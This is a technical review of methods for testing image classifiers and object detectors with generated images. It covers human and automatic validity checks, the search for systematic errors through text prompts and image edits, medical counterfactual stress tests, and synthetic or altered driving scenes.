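Riccio and Tonella's study covered five tools and three image classification tasks. It had 220 assessors, and two of them judged each image. Each tool produced 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers that the classifier misread, always starting from an image of a 5. Four of the tools also produced 20 misread ImageNet images each, starting from pictures of pizza.

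DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, while SINVAD and Dunn and colleagues' Feature Perturbations use a generator. DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline made of curves, moves the curves' control points, and redraws the digit. The table shows the share of images that people judged valid and, after the slash, the share of those valid images that kept their label.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
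|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% |
| SINVAD | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% |

For handwritten digits, nearly all the images from the two tools that use generators were valid, but more than 40% no longer matched their labels. The pixel tools preserved nearly all the labels, but their images stayed close to ones the tester already had. Label loss was most extreme in SINVAD's images of house numbers, which still looked like house numbers, but only about one in eleven still showed a 5.

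DLFuzz adds only slight noise to house-number images, which should not turn a 5 into another digit, yet the assessors saw a different digit in half of its valid images. Perhaps they would misread some of the originals too, since the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. If so, some of the label changes attributed to the other tools are also human error. Showing the same people some unaltered house numbers would measure how often they misread digits that no tool has changed.

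Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD did badly because it lets values in the generator leave the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations prevents this, but limiting the values solves the problem only partly at best. Maryam and colleagues clamped their latent vectors, yet with the larger step only 27 of their 78 valid house-number images kept their label.

### Automatic validators

Human checks are slow and cost money, so several groups have tried to automate them. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a VAE as a validator. They train it on the same images as the classifier, on the theory that it will reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. For each pixel of a test image x, the decoder returns a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single value. The validator then computes

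score(x) = p(x | μ, σ)

which is the probability of the original pixels given the reconstruction. It rejects the image if the score is below a threshold.

Dola and colleagues set the threshold by scoring two collections of images, one that should pass and one that should fail, and choosing the value that best separates them. For handwritten digits, the collection that should fail consists of pictures of clothes. SelfOracle, another validator of this type, uses only the reconstruction errors on the training images and sets the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms.

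Dola and colleagues used their validator to check tests from three tools. On average, they judged 42% of the tests invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic. They also found that invalid tests can inflate neuron coverage. For one small digit network, DeepXplore's valid images activated 69.2% of the neurons, and adding its invalid images raised the figure to 80.8%. A tester who aims for high coverage may therefore favour invalid images.

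However, the share of tests judged invalid depends on the validator. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generator that calculates an image's likelihood directly. The VAE had rejected from under 1% to 46% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, depending on the classifier under test, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Yet Riccio and Tonella's assessors accepted every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed. The two studies used different images, but that can hardly explain rejection rates of 0% and 100%.

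### Rejecting good images and accepting bad ones

Both kinds of validator measure how closely an image resembles the training data, not whether a person can recognise it. For example, MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so a validator can reject a digit on a slightly grey background even though a person can read it just as easily.

Riccio and Tonella found that the validators agreed with human assessors 78% of the time overall, but agreement varied widely between tools. The assessors agreed with one another on 93 of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, calling 75 valid and 18 invalid. Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 65 of the 75 valid digits and accepted all 18 invalid ones. DeepJanus drew its house numbers in black and white, whereas the training data consisted of colour photographs. The assessors recognised 46 of these house numbers, but both validators rejected all 46.

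A validator can also reject real photographs. The threshold that Dola and colleagues chose for house numbers rejected 2.4% of the real test photographs, or roughly 600 of 26,032. The validator rates these as the least typical pictures in the set, so a tester looking for rare failures has the most reason to keep them. An image of the pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk could be rejected in the same way. If the training data contain few such scenes, the detector is more likely to miss her, and the validator is more likely to discard the image that would reveal the miss.

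When the training data are varied, validators can make the opposite mistake and accept invalid images. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four from SINVAD in which both assessors saw no real object. A VAE that has learned to reconstruct many kinds of edges and textures can also reconstruct a meaningless patchwork of them. Likelihood scores have a related flaw, since a VAE trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles can give higher scores to house numbers, which it has never seen, than to images like those it was trained on. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) also argues that these validators only flag outliers and do not take the whole distribution into account.

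These validators cannot detect a changed label, because their scores ignore the class the tester expected. If a 4 has become a well-formed 9, it resembles the training data and passes. Both validators accepted all of SINVAD's house numbers, but when people checked the same images, they found that only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5.

### The case for automatic checks

Defenders of automatic validators argue first that they save human effort. Someone has to examine every failed test, and Dola and colleagues warn that developers may abandon a tool that keeps giving them meaningless images. A validator can also guide image generation. When Dola and colleagues added the score from a VAE-based validator to DeepXplore's objective, the tool produced more than five times as many valid handwritten digits and about 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. But the same VAE determined which images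 counted as valid, so the gain shows only that more images passed the VAE's check, and people might have judged them differently.

In a newer approach, software handles the easy cases and a person checks the rest. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues tried this in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) with a company that inspects power lines. The company had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs from South Korea, to imitate Canadian weather. Two trained labellers marked the edited images that were distorted or contained invented objects, and the researchers discarded the images the labellers disagreed on, roughly one in seven. Company experts then checked, for example, that a cracked insulator was still cracked after the edit. Of the 6,493 images that remained, 54.2% were valid.

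Ghobari and colleagues' tool compares each edited image with its original on 13 measures, such as differences in texture and colour. A small classifier uses these measures to classify the image, sends the image to a person when its confidence is too low, and learns from the person's label. It reached 96% accuracy with people labelling 19.5% of the images, and 99% with people labelling 43%. The experiment treated the human labels as correct, so all the errors at the 96% setting were among the images the software classified alone. It got about 5% of those wrong.

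This partly addresses the complaint about labels, because the experts counted an image as valid only if the edit had preserved the defect or its absence. The classifier therefore learned from examples of label preservation as well as image quality. But the method needs an original for comparison, so it does not suit images that a generator makes from a random latent vector. Because the disputed images were removed before the test, the 96% accuracy applies to cases people found fairly clear. On CIFAR-10, a public set of small pictures, reaching the same accuracy required people to label 48.8% of the images.

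Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, also combined the two kinds of check. Their software screened GAN images by the classifier's confidence and by similarity between images, and people then examined 25 of the handwritten digits that had passed. They accepted only 11. The researchers then tried truncation, which pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

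w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 0.6, the vector keeps 60% of its distance from the average. People now accepted 20 of 25 digits, but the accepted digits were less varied. The average difference between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152 on a standard perceptual scale. Truncation makes images more typical, so it also hinders a tester looking for unusual ones.

Dola and colleagues also propose including the validator in the finished product, which would pass an image to the classifier only if the validator accepted it and would otherwise report an error. Testers could then justifiably discard rejected images, because the classifier would never receive them in use. But the validator would become part of the system under test and would need its own tests, with a much wider range of inputs. For a car, the designers would also have to decide what the vehicle does when the validator rejects a frame that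 shows a pedestrian.

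## Finding systematic errors with text prompts and image edits

A developer can learn little from a single confirmed failure, such as a clear 4 that the classifier labels as a 9. The cause could be the slant, the thickness of a stroke or some quirk of that image, and adding the image to the training data may not fix any other errors. A report of a systematic error is more useful. If a tester finds that a detector misses pedestrians in dark coats in front of hedges at dusk, the developer can photograph such scenes, check whether the detector also fails on camera images, estimate how often a car will encounter these conditions, and train on more examples.

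Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, call such a group a systematic error if the classifier is likely to misread its members and most of the members share something that a person can name. They measure it as

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

where z is the group, R_f(z) is the classifier's average loss on it, and R_B(z) is the loss that nobody could avoid because some of the images are ambiguous. If fog hides a minivan completely, the classifier is not to blame for missing it. Nobody can measure R_B directly, so Metzen and colleagues choose classes and conditions in which the right answer should never be in doubt, and then treat it as zero.

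A description also has to be useful to its reader. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, asked software engineering experts to compare several kinds of explanation for a network's failures. Some explanations marked the parts of the input that mattered, and others gave broader features. In 28% of cases, the experts found none of them useful. A tester can at least check a description in words by generating more images that fit it and counting the errors.

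### Captioning the errors

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built a procedure around that check. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on classes from ImageNet. With flies it works like this:

1. Imagen, a text-to-image model, draws many images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier misreads is the baseline error rate. Confusions between closely related classes don't count.

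2. The tool sorts the misread images by the wrong answer, for example all the flies that the classifier took for bees. It can also group images that look alike to a neural network.

3. Flamingo, a captioning model, describes the images in short sentences. For one fly, these mention a blurred green background, a sharply focused insect and the yellow flower it is sitting on. Every caption has to begin with the original prompt, so it always names the right class.

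4. Imagen draws new images from the full caption, and the tool measures the error rate again. The caption is a candidate explanation only if the new rate is higher than the baseline.

5. The tool shortens the caption. It adds each sentence to the original prompt separately, keeps the most harmful one and tries dropping its adjectives. For the fly, this leaves "it is on a flower".

Step 4 matters most. A captioning model will always mention some feature, such as a green background, but that feature may be just as common among the flies that the classifier labels correctly. Generating new images from the caption tests whether the feature predicts errors.

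| Class and added words | All errors | One particular error |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |

By these figures, putting a crayfish in a net makes the classifier 3,721 times as likely to mistake it for a chainlink fence. The ratio is large mainly because the baseline is tiny, and the classifier still made no serious mistake on about 94% of the crayfish in nets. Wiles and colleagues generated images until they had 20 errors of the chosen kind, which took 9.1 million images for the cat baseline alone. Chance can easily shift a count of 20 by a fifth or more, so the exact multiples are uncertain, though the direction of the results is reliable.

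The rates also don't apply to photographs. On ImageNet's test pictures, the classifier got 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish wrong, far more than on the generated baselines. Wiles and colleagues suspect that Imagen generates unusually typical examples. Developers can therefore use the rates to compare prompts, but not to estimate how often the classifier will fail in use.

The automatic search can also miss failures in unusual scenes, because it starts from errors on images generated from a plain prompt, which rarely show such scenes. It missed the description of a Persian cat walking in snow, for example. When Wiles and colleagues wrote that prompt themselves, the classifier predicted "snow leopard" five times as often as it did with the green background, and its total error rate rose to 8.15%.

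### Searching a list of attributes

Metzen and colleagues generate such scenes directly from text prompts. Someone who knows the operational design domain lists the attributes to vary, and their tool, PromptAttack, searches combinations of them for systematic errors. They tested it on images of minivans.

1. The tester lists the values of each attribute: 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, where one value of each is neutral. Together they give 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 subgroups.

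2. The tool picks 1,230 of these in such a way that every combination of values from any three attributes occurs at least once. Orange, snowy and forest, for example, must appear together somewhere, with some viewpoint and some size. Software testers call this combinatorial testing. The three longest lists alone have 13 × 15 × 6 = 1,170 combinations, so the selection could hardly be smaller.

3. A template turns each selected subgroup into a prompt, and Stable Diffusion draws 16 images from it. This takes 19,680 images, compared with about 300,000 for all the subgroups.

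4. The tool ranks the subgroups by

score = median over the 16 images of (1 − confidence in "minivan")

It looks for one particular mistake using the median confidence in that wrong class, which keeps a few badly drawn images from determining the result.

5. The tester generates more images for the top subgroups and measures how often the classifier really gets them wrong.

One of the worst prompts asked for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowploughs. Changing only one attribute of a neutral minivan did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that snowploughs are often orange and surrounded by snow, and that a rear view would hide a plough at the front.

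In a second experiment, Metzen and colleagues used the same search to look for errors that harm particular groups of people, covering 12,150 descriptions of people with 1,371 prompts. For some subgroups, including older African men with long hair, one classifier scored "ape" above "human" on up to 25% of the images. They compared only those two of the classifier's thousands of classes, so in ordinary use another class might have scored higher than both. The generated men also looked much alike, and Metzen and colleagues think the weakness affects a narrower group than the prompt describes.

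Prompting for each subgroup separately gives much better coverage than relying on a general prompt to produce them all. Metzen and colleagues defined 100 kinds of car by colour, background and body type, and generated 40,000 images in two ways. The rarest kind made up less than 0.01% of the images when the prompt just asked for a car, but every kind made up at least 0.5% when each had its own prompt. However, this search covers only the subgroups the tester thought to list. Captioning the errors needs no list, so the two procedures suit different stages of a test.

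### Changing one attribute of an image

A generated image of a fly on a flower differs from a baseline image of a fly in pose, lighting and sharpness, as well as in the flower. Counterfactual editing removes most of these unintended differences by changing one attribute of an existing image. LANCE, a 2023 tool, captions a photograph, uses a language model to change one detail of the caption, and edits the photograph to match. If the classifier classifies the original correctly but the edited version incorrectly, the changed detail is the likely cause.

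Dataset Interfaces, also from 2023, has the same aim and generates pictures of a class with one attribute changed, such as the background or the lighting. Metzen and colleagues point out that a tool that tests single changes would not find their orange minivan, which the classifier got wrong only when several attributes changed together.

Counterfactual editing depends on everything else in the image staying the same, which an image editor can't guarantee. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used Imagen 3 to edit aerial pictures. Sometimes the model left in vehicles it should have removed, or failed to turn a sunny scene cloudy. In one case it changed the weather but also moved and recoloured the cars. This kind of failure is the most misleading, because a detector that now misses a car may be reacting to the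 new colour rather than the weather.

AdaVision (2022) uses real pictures, which avoids the errors that image generators make. It searches LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for pictures that fit a description, and a person steers the search towards descriptions on which the model fails. It matches pictures to descriptions with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text. This gives direct evidence about photographs, but the method can find only what somebody has put online, and every round takes a person's time. Metzen and colleagues therefore see an advantage for automatic search when developers have to audit many models or repeat the audit often.

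### When the picture does not match the prompt

A generator can fail to follow a prompt by drawing the wrong object or by putting the right object in the wrong setting. Drawing the wrong object creates a false error, because the classifier is marked wrong for not naming something that isn't in the picture. In one of Wiles and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, but the picture showed a lemon and no visible saltshaker. For unambiguous prompts, Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time, which is higher than the classifier's baseline error rate for flies, crayfish or Persian cats. A reported error rate of 1% or 2% is therefore unreliable until someone has checked the images.

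Comparing the two error rates does not fully solve this. Wiles and colleagues note that prompts with several objects in complicated arrangements lead to more drawing mistakes. A longer caption can therefore raise the measured error rate even if the classifier is perfect.

If a generated image shows the right object but not the setting in the prompt, the classifier's error is real but the prompt misdescribes it. One of Metzen and colleagues' top prompts specified the front of a minivan with people in the sunshine. A classifier mistook many of the resulting images for pickup trucks, but the images often contained no people. Stable Diffusion also tended to draw "lightning" as good lighting. A developer who photographed minivans among crowds or in thunderstorms based on these prompts would be collecting the wrong data.

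Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to check how often a generated car matched the colour, background and body type in its prompt. On average 89% matched all three, and no subgroup fell below 85%. These figures are estimates by another neural network, but they suggest that about one picture in nine is labelled with the wrong subgroup.

A second experiment shows that following the prompt matters more than image quality when a generator is used to find a described weakness. Metzen and colleagues built 20 classifiers for cars and trucks, gave each a deliberate weakness for one combination, such as red sedans in a forest, and recorded how high the search ranked that combination. The search worked much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two newer versions, in which the colour of the car leaked into the background. Cutting the number of denoising steps to five made the pictures visibly worse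 but did little harm to the search.

Panev and colleagues have another way to handle images that don't match their prompts. After Imagen 3 generates an aerial scene, a second model labels the scene type, season and weather, and the tool groups the image by those labels instead of by the prompt. This corrects the description as long as the second model's labels are right, but the prompts no longer control how many images each group gets.

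### Weak groups that appear by chance

A search over many small samples will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a classifier misreads 10% of the images in each of 1,230 subgroups, so none is harder than the others. A tester generates 16 images per subgroup and expects one or two errors in each. The chance of five or more errors in a given subgroup is about 1.7%, so around 21 subgroups will show an error rate above 30% through luck alone. These subgroups will fill the top of the ranking, and the tester can easily think of a plausible explanation for them, such as a reason why green minivans by a lake should be difficult.

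The search for minivan errors had more chances than this, because Metzen and colleagues looked for 11 wrong answers in each of five classifiers. Using the median gives some protection, because bad luck has to affect about half the images in a subgroup before the median moves much. But the tool still selects the highest of many noisy scores, so some of the problem remains.

The remedy is to generate new images for the selected subgroups and discard the old score. With 400 new images, a subgroup whose true error rate is 10% will nearly always score between 7% and 13%, so subgroups that scored high by luck no longer stand out. Metzen and colleagues generated 400 or 1,000 images for the examples they present, and the effect persisted. The classifier VGG16 classified 25% of the images of orange minivans in snow as "snowplough". Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish comparisons ten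 times. The chosen error was practically absent with the plain prompts and averaged 0.58% for flies on flowers and 2.09% for crayfish in nets. A difference that consistent would arise by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 cases.

Testing on new images from the same generator rules out chance as the explanation for an error, but it doesn't rule out systematic flaws in the generator. If the generator draws orange minivans with something that looks like a plough, it will probably do so in the next 400 images too.

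### Do synthetic weaknesses predict real ones?

In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have studied synthetic images much more as training data than as a way to probe a detector. They add that conclusions from a synthetic test are only as good as the images' likeness to reality. Few studies measure that likeness directly by comparing errors on matched real and generated images.

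Wiles and colleagues first tried other generators. The classifier mistook none of 30 flies generated by DALL·E 2 for a bee, but it mistook nine when the prompt included the flower, so the effect does not depend on Imagen. They then collected 30 photographs for each description through Google's image search. Bee errors rose from zero to two when the fly was on a flower, and fence errors rose from zero to four when the crayfish was in a net. Both increases are in the expected direction, but the counts are very small. If the net made no difference, all four fence errors would still fall among the net photographs about 6% of the time. If the flower made no difference, both bee errors would fall among the flower photographs about 25% of the time.

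A larger check tested 36 more descriptions, using up to 100 photographs per prompt and five copies of ResNet-50. For six of the descriptions, the error also became more common on real photographs. The classifiers mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% of flying robins. The size of the effect could differ greatly between generated images and photographs. Adding a flame raised the share of lighters mistaken for candles to 42% on generated images but only 2.6% on photographs.

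In the other 30 cases, no photograph produced the expected error with either description. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal it. That explains the rare errors but not the common ones. The classifier mistook 42% of generated images of white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs, and at a similar rate, 100 photographs would have produced dozens of errors. Either the photographs did not fit the description, or the weakness was largely a product of the generator.

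Metzen and colleagues selected 16 real photographs from LAION-5B that matched the orange minivan in snow. VGG16 misclassified 8 of them as snowploughs, which supports the finding. But ConvNeXt-B, a newer classifier, misclassified 6, although it had made this mistake on only 1% of the generated images. Metzen and colleagues cite that 1% as evidence that the generated images do show minivans. It is good evidence for that, but it did not predict how often ConvNeXt-B would fail on the photographs. Sixteen hand-picked photographs aren't enough to determine how large the real difference is.

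#### Aerial photographs

Panev and colleagues studied detectors that find vehicles in overhead images. They trained three architectures (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet) on each of three real datasets, then tested the nine resulting detectors on 5,453 generated images of nine scene types. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports false ones. All nine detectors scored clearly lower on city scenes than they did overall, as did seven on industrial scenes and two on desert scenes.

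Panev and colleagues then added to the training data about 2,000 real photographs of each weak scene type from Miami, Los Angeles and the outskirts of Phoenix. Scores rose in nearly every case, with the largest gain for a ViTDet detector, from 81.6% to 95.0%. When they instead added the same number of pictures from two other collections, the gains were smaller, and scores for two of the architectures often fell. However, one of those collections is a weak baseline because it consists of ordinary photographs rather than aerial ones.

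Panev and colleagues conclude that the synthetic scores closely match real weaknesses. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the rise from 81.6% to 95.0% was measured on generated pictures. Real photographs of Miami helped detectors with generated cities, so the two kinds of picture have something important in common. But the paper doesn't report scores for each scene type on real photographs, or a correlation between those scores and the synthetic ones, and both would be needed to show that the detectors had been weak on real cities.

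A shortage of training examples can't fully explain the low city scores, because city scenes are among the most common in one of the three training datasets, and the detectors trained on it also did badly on them. The labels may also have lowered the scores. Two models proposed 53,885 boxes around vehicles, and people approved 58.5% of them. They could reject a box but did not add missing ones, so a detector lost points for finding a vehicle that both models had overlooked. This may happen most often in crowded streets.

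#### Medical scans

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, made the comparison that the aerial study lacks. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays or to grade breast density in mammograms, using scans from one make of scanner or from patients of one recorded sex. They then edited the test scans with a type of VAE, which encoded each scan, replaced the scanner type or recorded sex, and decoded a new scan from the same latent variables. Reusing the latent variables should leave the anatomy largely unchanged.

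For each edit, Stammel and colleagues also assembled real scans from the other scanner or the other sex, with the same mix of diagnoses. They could then compare how much a classifier's score changed on the edited scans and on the real ones. As a baseline, they applied simple alterations such as blur and higher contrast.

| What changed | Correlation with the real change, edited scans | Best simple alteration | Edited scans gave the right direction |
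|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a synthetic test can predict a real change in performance, but the correlations somewhat overstate how well it does so. Each correlation pools several changes. In the scanner experiment, nine classifiers moved to a scanner that lowered their scores and nine moved to one that raised them, so a test that only distinguishes these two groups will still show a high correlation.

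Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was only 0.49 in that experiment, so the ranking from the edited scans had about 114 of the 153 possible pairs of classifiers in the right order. The edited scans' perfect record on direction suggests that these include all 81 pairs across the two groups. If so, only 33 of the remaining 72 pairs were in the right order, which is no better than guessing. A hospital could use the edited scans to predict whether a change of scanner would worsen a classifier's performance, but not which of several classifiers would handle the change best. The rankings agreed better when the recorded sex changed (0.70) or both attributes did (0.83).

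For one of the three mammography scanners, the fall was also much smaller on the edited scans than on the real ones. Stammel and colleagues report no significance tests, because the pooled results share architectures and test patients and so are not independent. No radiologist judged whether the edited scans were plausible.

The VAE learned from the target scanner's images, without their diagnoses. The method could therefore help a hospital with many scans from a new machine and few confirmed cases of pneumonia, but a manufacturer could not use it before its scanner has produced any images.

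## Synthetic driving scenes for testing perception

Most of the tests so far used images with one main subject, such as a digit, a minivan or a chest. A driving scene has several, and the detector has to find and correctly locate each one. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat may be half hidden behind a parked van while headlights shine into the camera.

A tester who builds a synthetic driving scene places every object and so knows its true position. For real photographs, people have to label the objects. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, cite an average of more than 90 minutes to label one street photograph in detail.

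The true positions make it possible to score a detector's boxes. The usual measure is

intersection over union = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

and a box typically counts as correct if it scores above 0.5. A box of the right size that is off by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5. For a car seen from behind, that is an error of about 60 cm. Two rates then summarise a set of images:

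precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes drawn

recall = correct boxes ÷ all objects present

Testers make scenes by rendering them from a program, by altering photographs of real streets, or by repainting the frames of a driving simulator.

### Scenes written as programs

Placing objects at random produces mostly useless scenes. With a dozen cars, some would face sideways and others would overlap. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for describing sensible ones. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. In words, a program for a badly parked car goes like this:

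1. Put the camera car at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic.
2. Pick a random point on the kerb that the camera can see.
3. Pick an angle between 10° and 20°, to the left or to the right.
4. Put a second car half a metre to the left of that point, turned by that angle from the direction of the road.

The code for this takes about five lines, because Scenic chooses the car's model and colour from default distributions. It discards any scene in which objects overlap, leave the map or fall outside the camera's view. Testers can add their own requirements, for example that the second car is 5 to 20 metres away. Scenic keeps sampling scenes until one meets all the requirements, which took a few seconds at most in the programs that Fremont and colleagues tried. A graphics engine then renders the scene. The researchers used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which offers 14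 kinds of weather.

Researchers trained SqueezeDet, a car detector, on 4,000 rendered images and tested it on two sets, one at noon in sunshine and one at midnight in rain. It found nearly all the cars in both (recall was 94.3% at noon and 92.8% at midnight), but precision fell from 85.7% to 72.8%, meaning that 27% of its boxes were wrong on rainy nights, compared with 14% at noon. False detections are more likely to cause needless braking than a collision. Because the time and the weather changed together, the test can't show which of them lowered precision.

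A program also lets the tester try variations of a scene that caused a failure. In one image, SqueezeDet detected one car as three, a precision of 33.3%. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that each kept part of this scene fixed and varied the rest, and rendered 150 images from each. Precision rose to 80.3% when only the car's model and colour varied, but only to 50.5% when the background did. All nine scores were above 33.3%, which is unsurprising because the original scene was chosen for its failure. The differences between the scores suggest that the car's appearance mattered most, but it wasn't the whole cause, because precision was only 61.3% when the background varied along with the model and colour.

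### Rules for the scenes that fail

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated this search for causes in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, again using SqueezeDet and the same game.

1. The tester writes a Scenic program for a situation, such as a car cutting across a striped traffic island 5 to 20 metres ahead.
2. The engine renders 950 scenes, and the tool marks the detector's output on each as correct or incorrect.
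3. The tool builds a table with one row per scene, listing the hour, the weather, each car's model, colour, heading and distance, and whether the detector was correct.
4. An algorithm searches the table for conditions that go with errors.
5. The tester adds these conditions to the program, renders 500 new scenes and counts the errors again.

Kim and colleagues tried two algorithms for step 4. A decision tree splits the rows with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car is closer than 9 metres, until each group is mostly correct or mostly incorrect. The anchors method starts from one scene and looks for a few features that alone make the same result very likely. It needs many trials, so to avoid rendering an image for each one, they ran it on a simple model that predicts the detector's success from the table.

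| Situation | Incorrect before | Incorrect with the rule | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | closer than 8.84 m, one particular model |
| One car hiding another | 27.7% | 44.9% | closer than 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather but "neutral" |
| Three cars merging, low sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | before 8:00, "neutral" weather, one car's heading, another's colour |
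| Car suddenly changing lanes | 10.4% | 57.3% | three particular models, three colour ranges |

The new scenes in step 5 protect against patterns that arose by chance in the first 950 scenes. But Kim and colleagues ran each algorithm with and without information about the detector's neurons, and the table shows the best of the four results. For the lane change, the four results ranged from 9.9%, slightly below the original rate, to 57.3%.

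A developer can act on the traffic-island rule by collecting photographs of that vehicle at close range. The lane-change rule is much less useful, because only about one scene in 180,000 meets all six conditions if the game draws models and colours uniformly, as it does here by default. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 87% of the feature space, which is hard to reconcile with such narrow conditions.

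"Incorrect" also needs care, because it doesn't always mean that the detector missed a car. An image counts as correct if

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

is above 0.8. If the detector finds the only car in a scene but draws one extra box, F1 is 0.67 and the image is incorrect. If it finds three cars out of four and draws no extra boxes, F1 is 0.86 and the image is correct, even if the missing car is the one changing lanes. A tester who cares about collisions would do better to derive rules for missed cars alone.

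Even a rendered scene can have wrong labels. The game sometimes added pedestrians near the camera that were not in the program, and offered no way to remove them or record their positions. SqueezeDet often misclassified them as cars, causing errors that no condition in the table could explain. In the version that Fremont and colleagues describe, Scenic's visibility check considers only distance and viewing angle. A car completely hidden behind a bus would therefore count as visible, and the detector would be penalized for missing it.

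Kim and colleagues suggested moving to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that gives the tester full control. Later work has used CARLA and made Scenic programs easier to write. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic programs for CARLA, and *ScenicRules* (2026) generates programs from a list of manoeuvres and spatial relations. These programs also describe how cars behave over time, such as following a lane and braking when something comes within ten metres.

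### Altering photographs of real streets

Images from a game engine look computer-generated, while altered photographs keep most of what a real camera recorded. The earliest work that used generative models to alter photographs changed the weather. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaced DeepTest's image filters with a network that combines VAEs and GANs. The network was trained on sunny road photographs and on 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos.

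The training needs no pairs of photographs showing the same road in both conditions. Separate encoders for sunny and snowy images learn to produce the same latent vector for the same road. To add snow, the tool encodes a sunny photograph and passes the vector to the snow decoder. Training also requires that an image translated to snow and back match the original, which discourages the network from generating a different road.

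Zhang and colleagues then compared the steering angles that three driving networks gave for each original image and its translation. Like Tian and colleagues, they allowed some difference between the angles, and they reported thousands of inconsistencies. They judged image quality by eye and did not check automatically whether each road had kept its shape. If a translated road bends slightly more than the original, a different steering angle is correct.

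#### Inserting objects

Woodlief and colleagues changed the contents of the scene and updated the labels to match. They started from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel. To add a car, their tool cuts one out of another photograph and pastes it at the same pixel position, provided that

- nothing in the source photograph covers the car, and its longer side measures at least 100 pixels;
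- the vanishing points of the two photographs lie in the same quarter of the image, so that the perspective roughly matches;
- the lower left corner of the car falls on the road;
- the car's median brightness is within about 2% of the area it will cover.

The tool then marks the pasted pixels as "car". It can add pedestrians in the same way and change the colour of existing cars.

Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 altered images, 50,000 each by adding a car, adding a person and changing a colour. They ran five leading segmentation systems, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, on these images. They counted an inconsistency when the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point, and found 1,210, or about one for every 620 runs. Adding a car caused 877 of them, adding a person 280 and changing a colour 53.

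The system made some of its worst errors on objects behind the pasted one. In one image, a pasted pedestrian covered part of a bus, and the system labelled the bus a train. In another, a pasted car covered part of a truck. The system labelled much of the truck as building, and the score fell by 23.3 points. Tests with one object per image can't reveal such errors.

However, small objects barely affect the measure. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so a pedestrian 100 pixels tall and 40 wide fills about 0.2% of it. A system could miss the pedestrian completely and stay well below the one-point limit.

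Many of the inconsistencies came from unrealistic images. Three people examined every image that lowered a system's score by five points or more, along with a tenth of the others, and rejected an image if any of them found it unrealistic. For four of the five systems, they rejected between 47% and 75% of the images that lowered the score by five to ten points. Typical faults were a car of the wrong size, a missing shadow, or a car pasted on top of a person walking a dog. Woodlief and colleagues tried to train a network to remove such images, but it learned to recognise all pasted images and couldn't tell realistic ones from unrealistic ones.

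#### Newer image models

In 2022, Woodlief and colleagues found that removing a car with inpainting, in which a network fills in a missing part of an image, left visible distortions. Current diffusion models fill gaps far better, but a detector may still react to traces of the editing. Recent studies have tested whether this happens.

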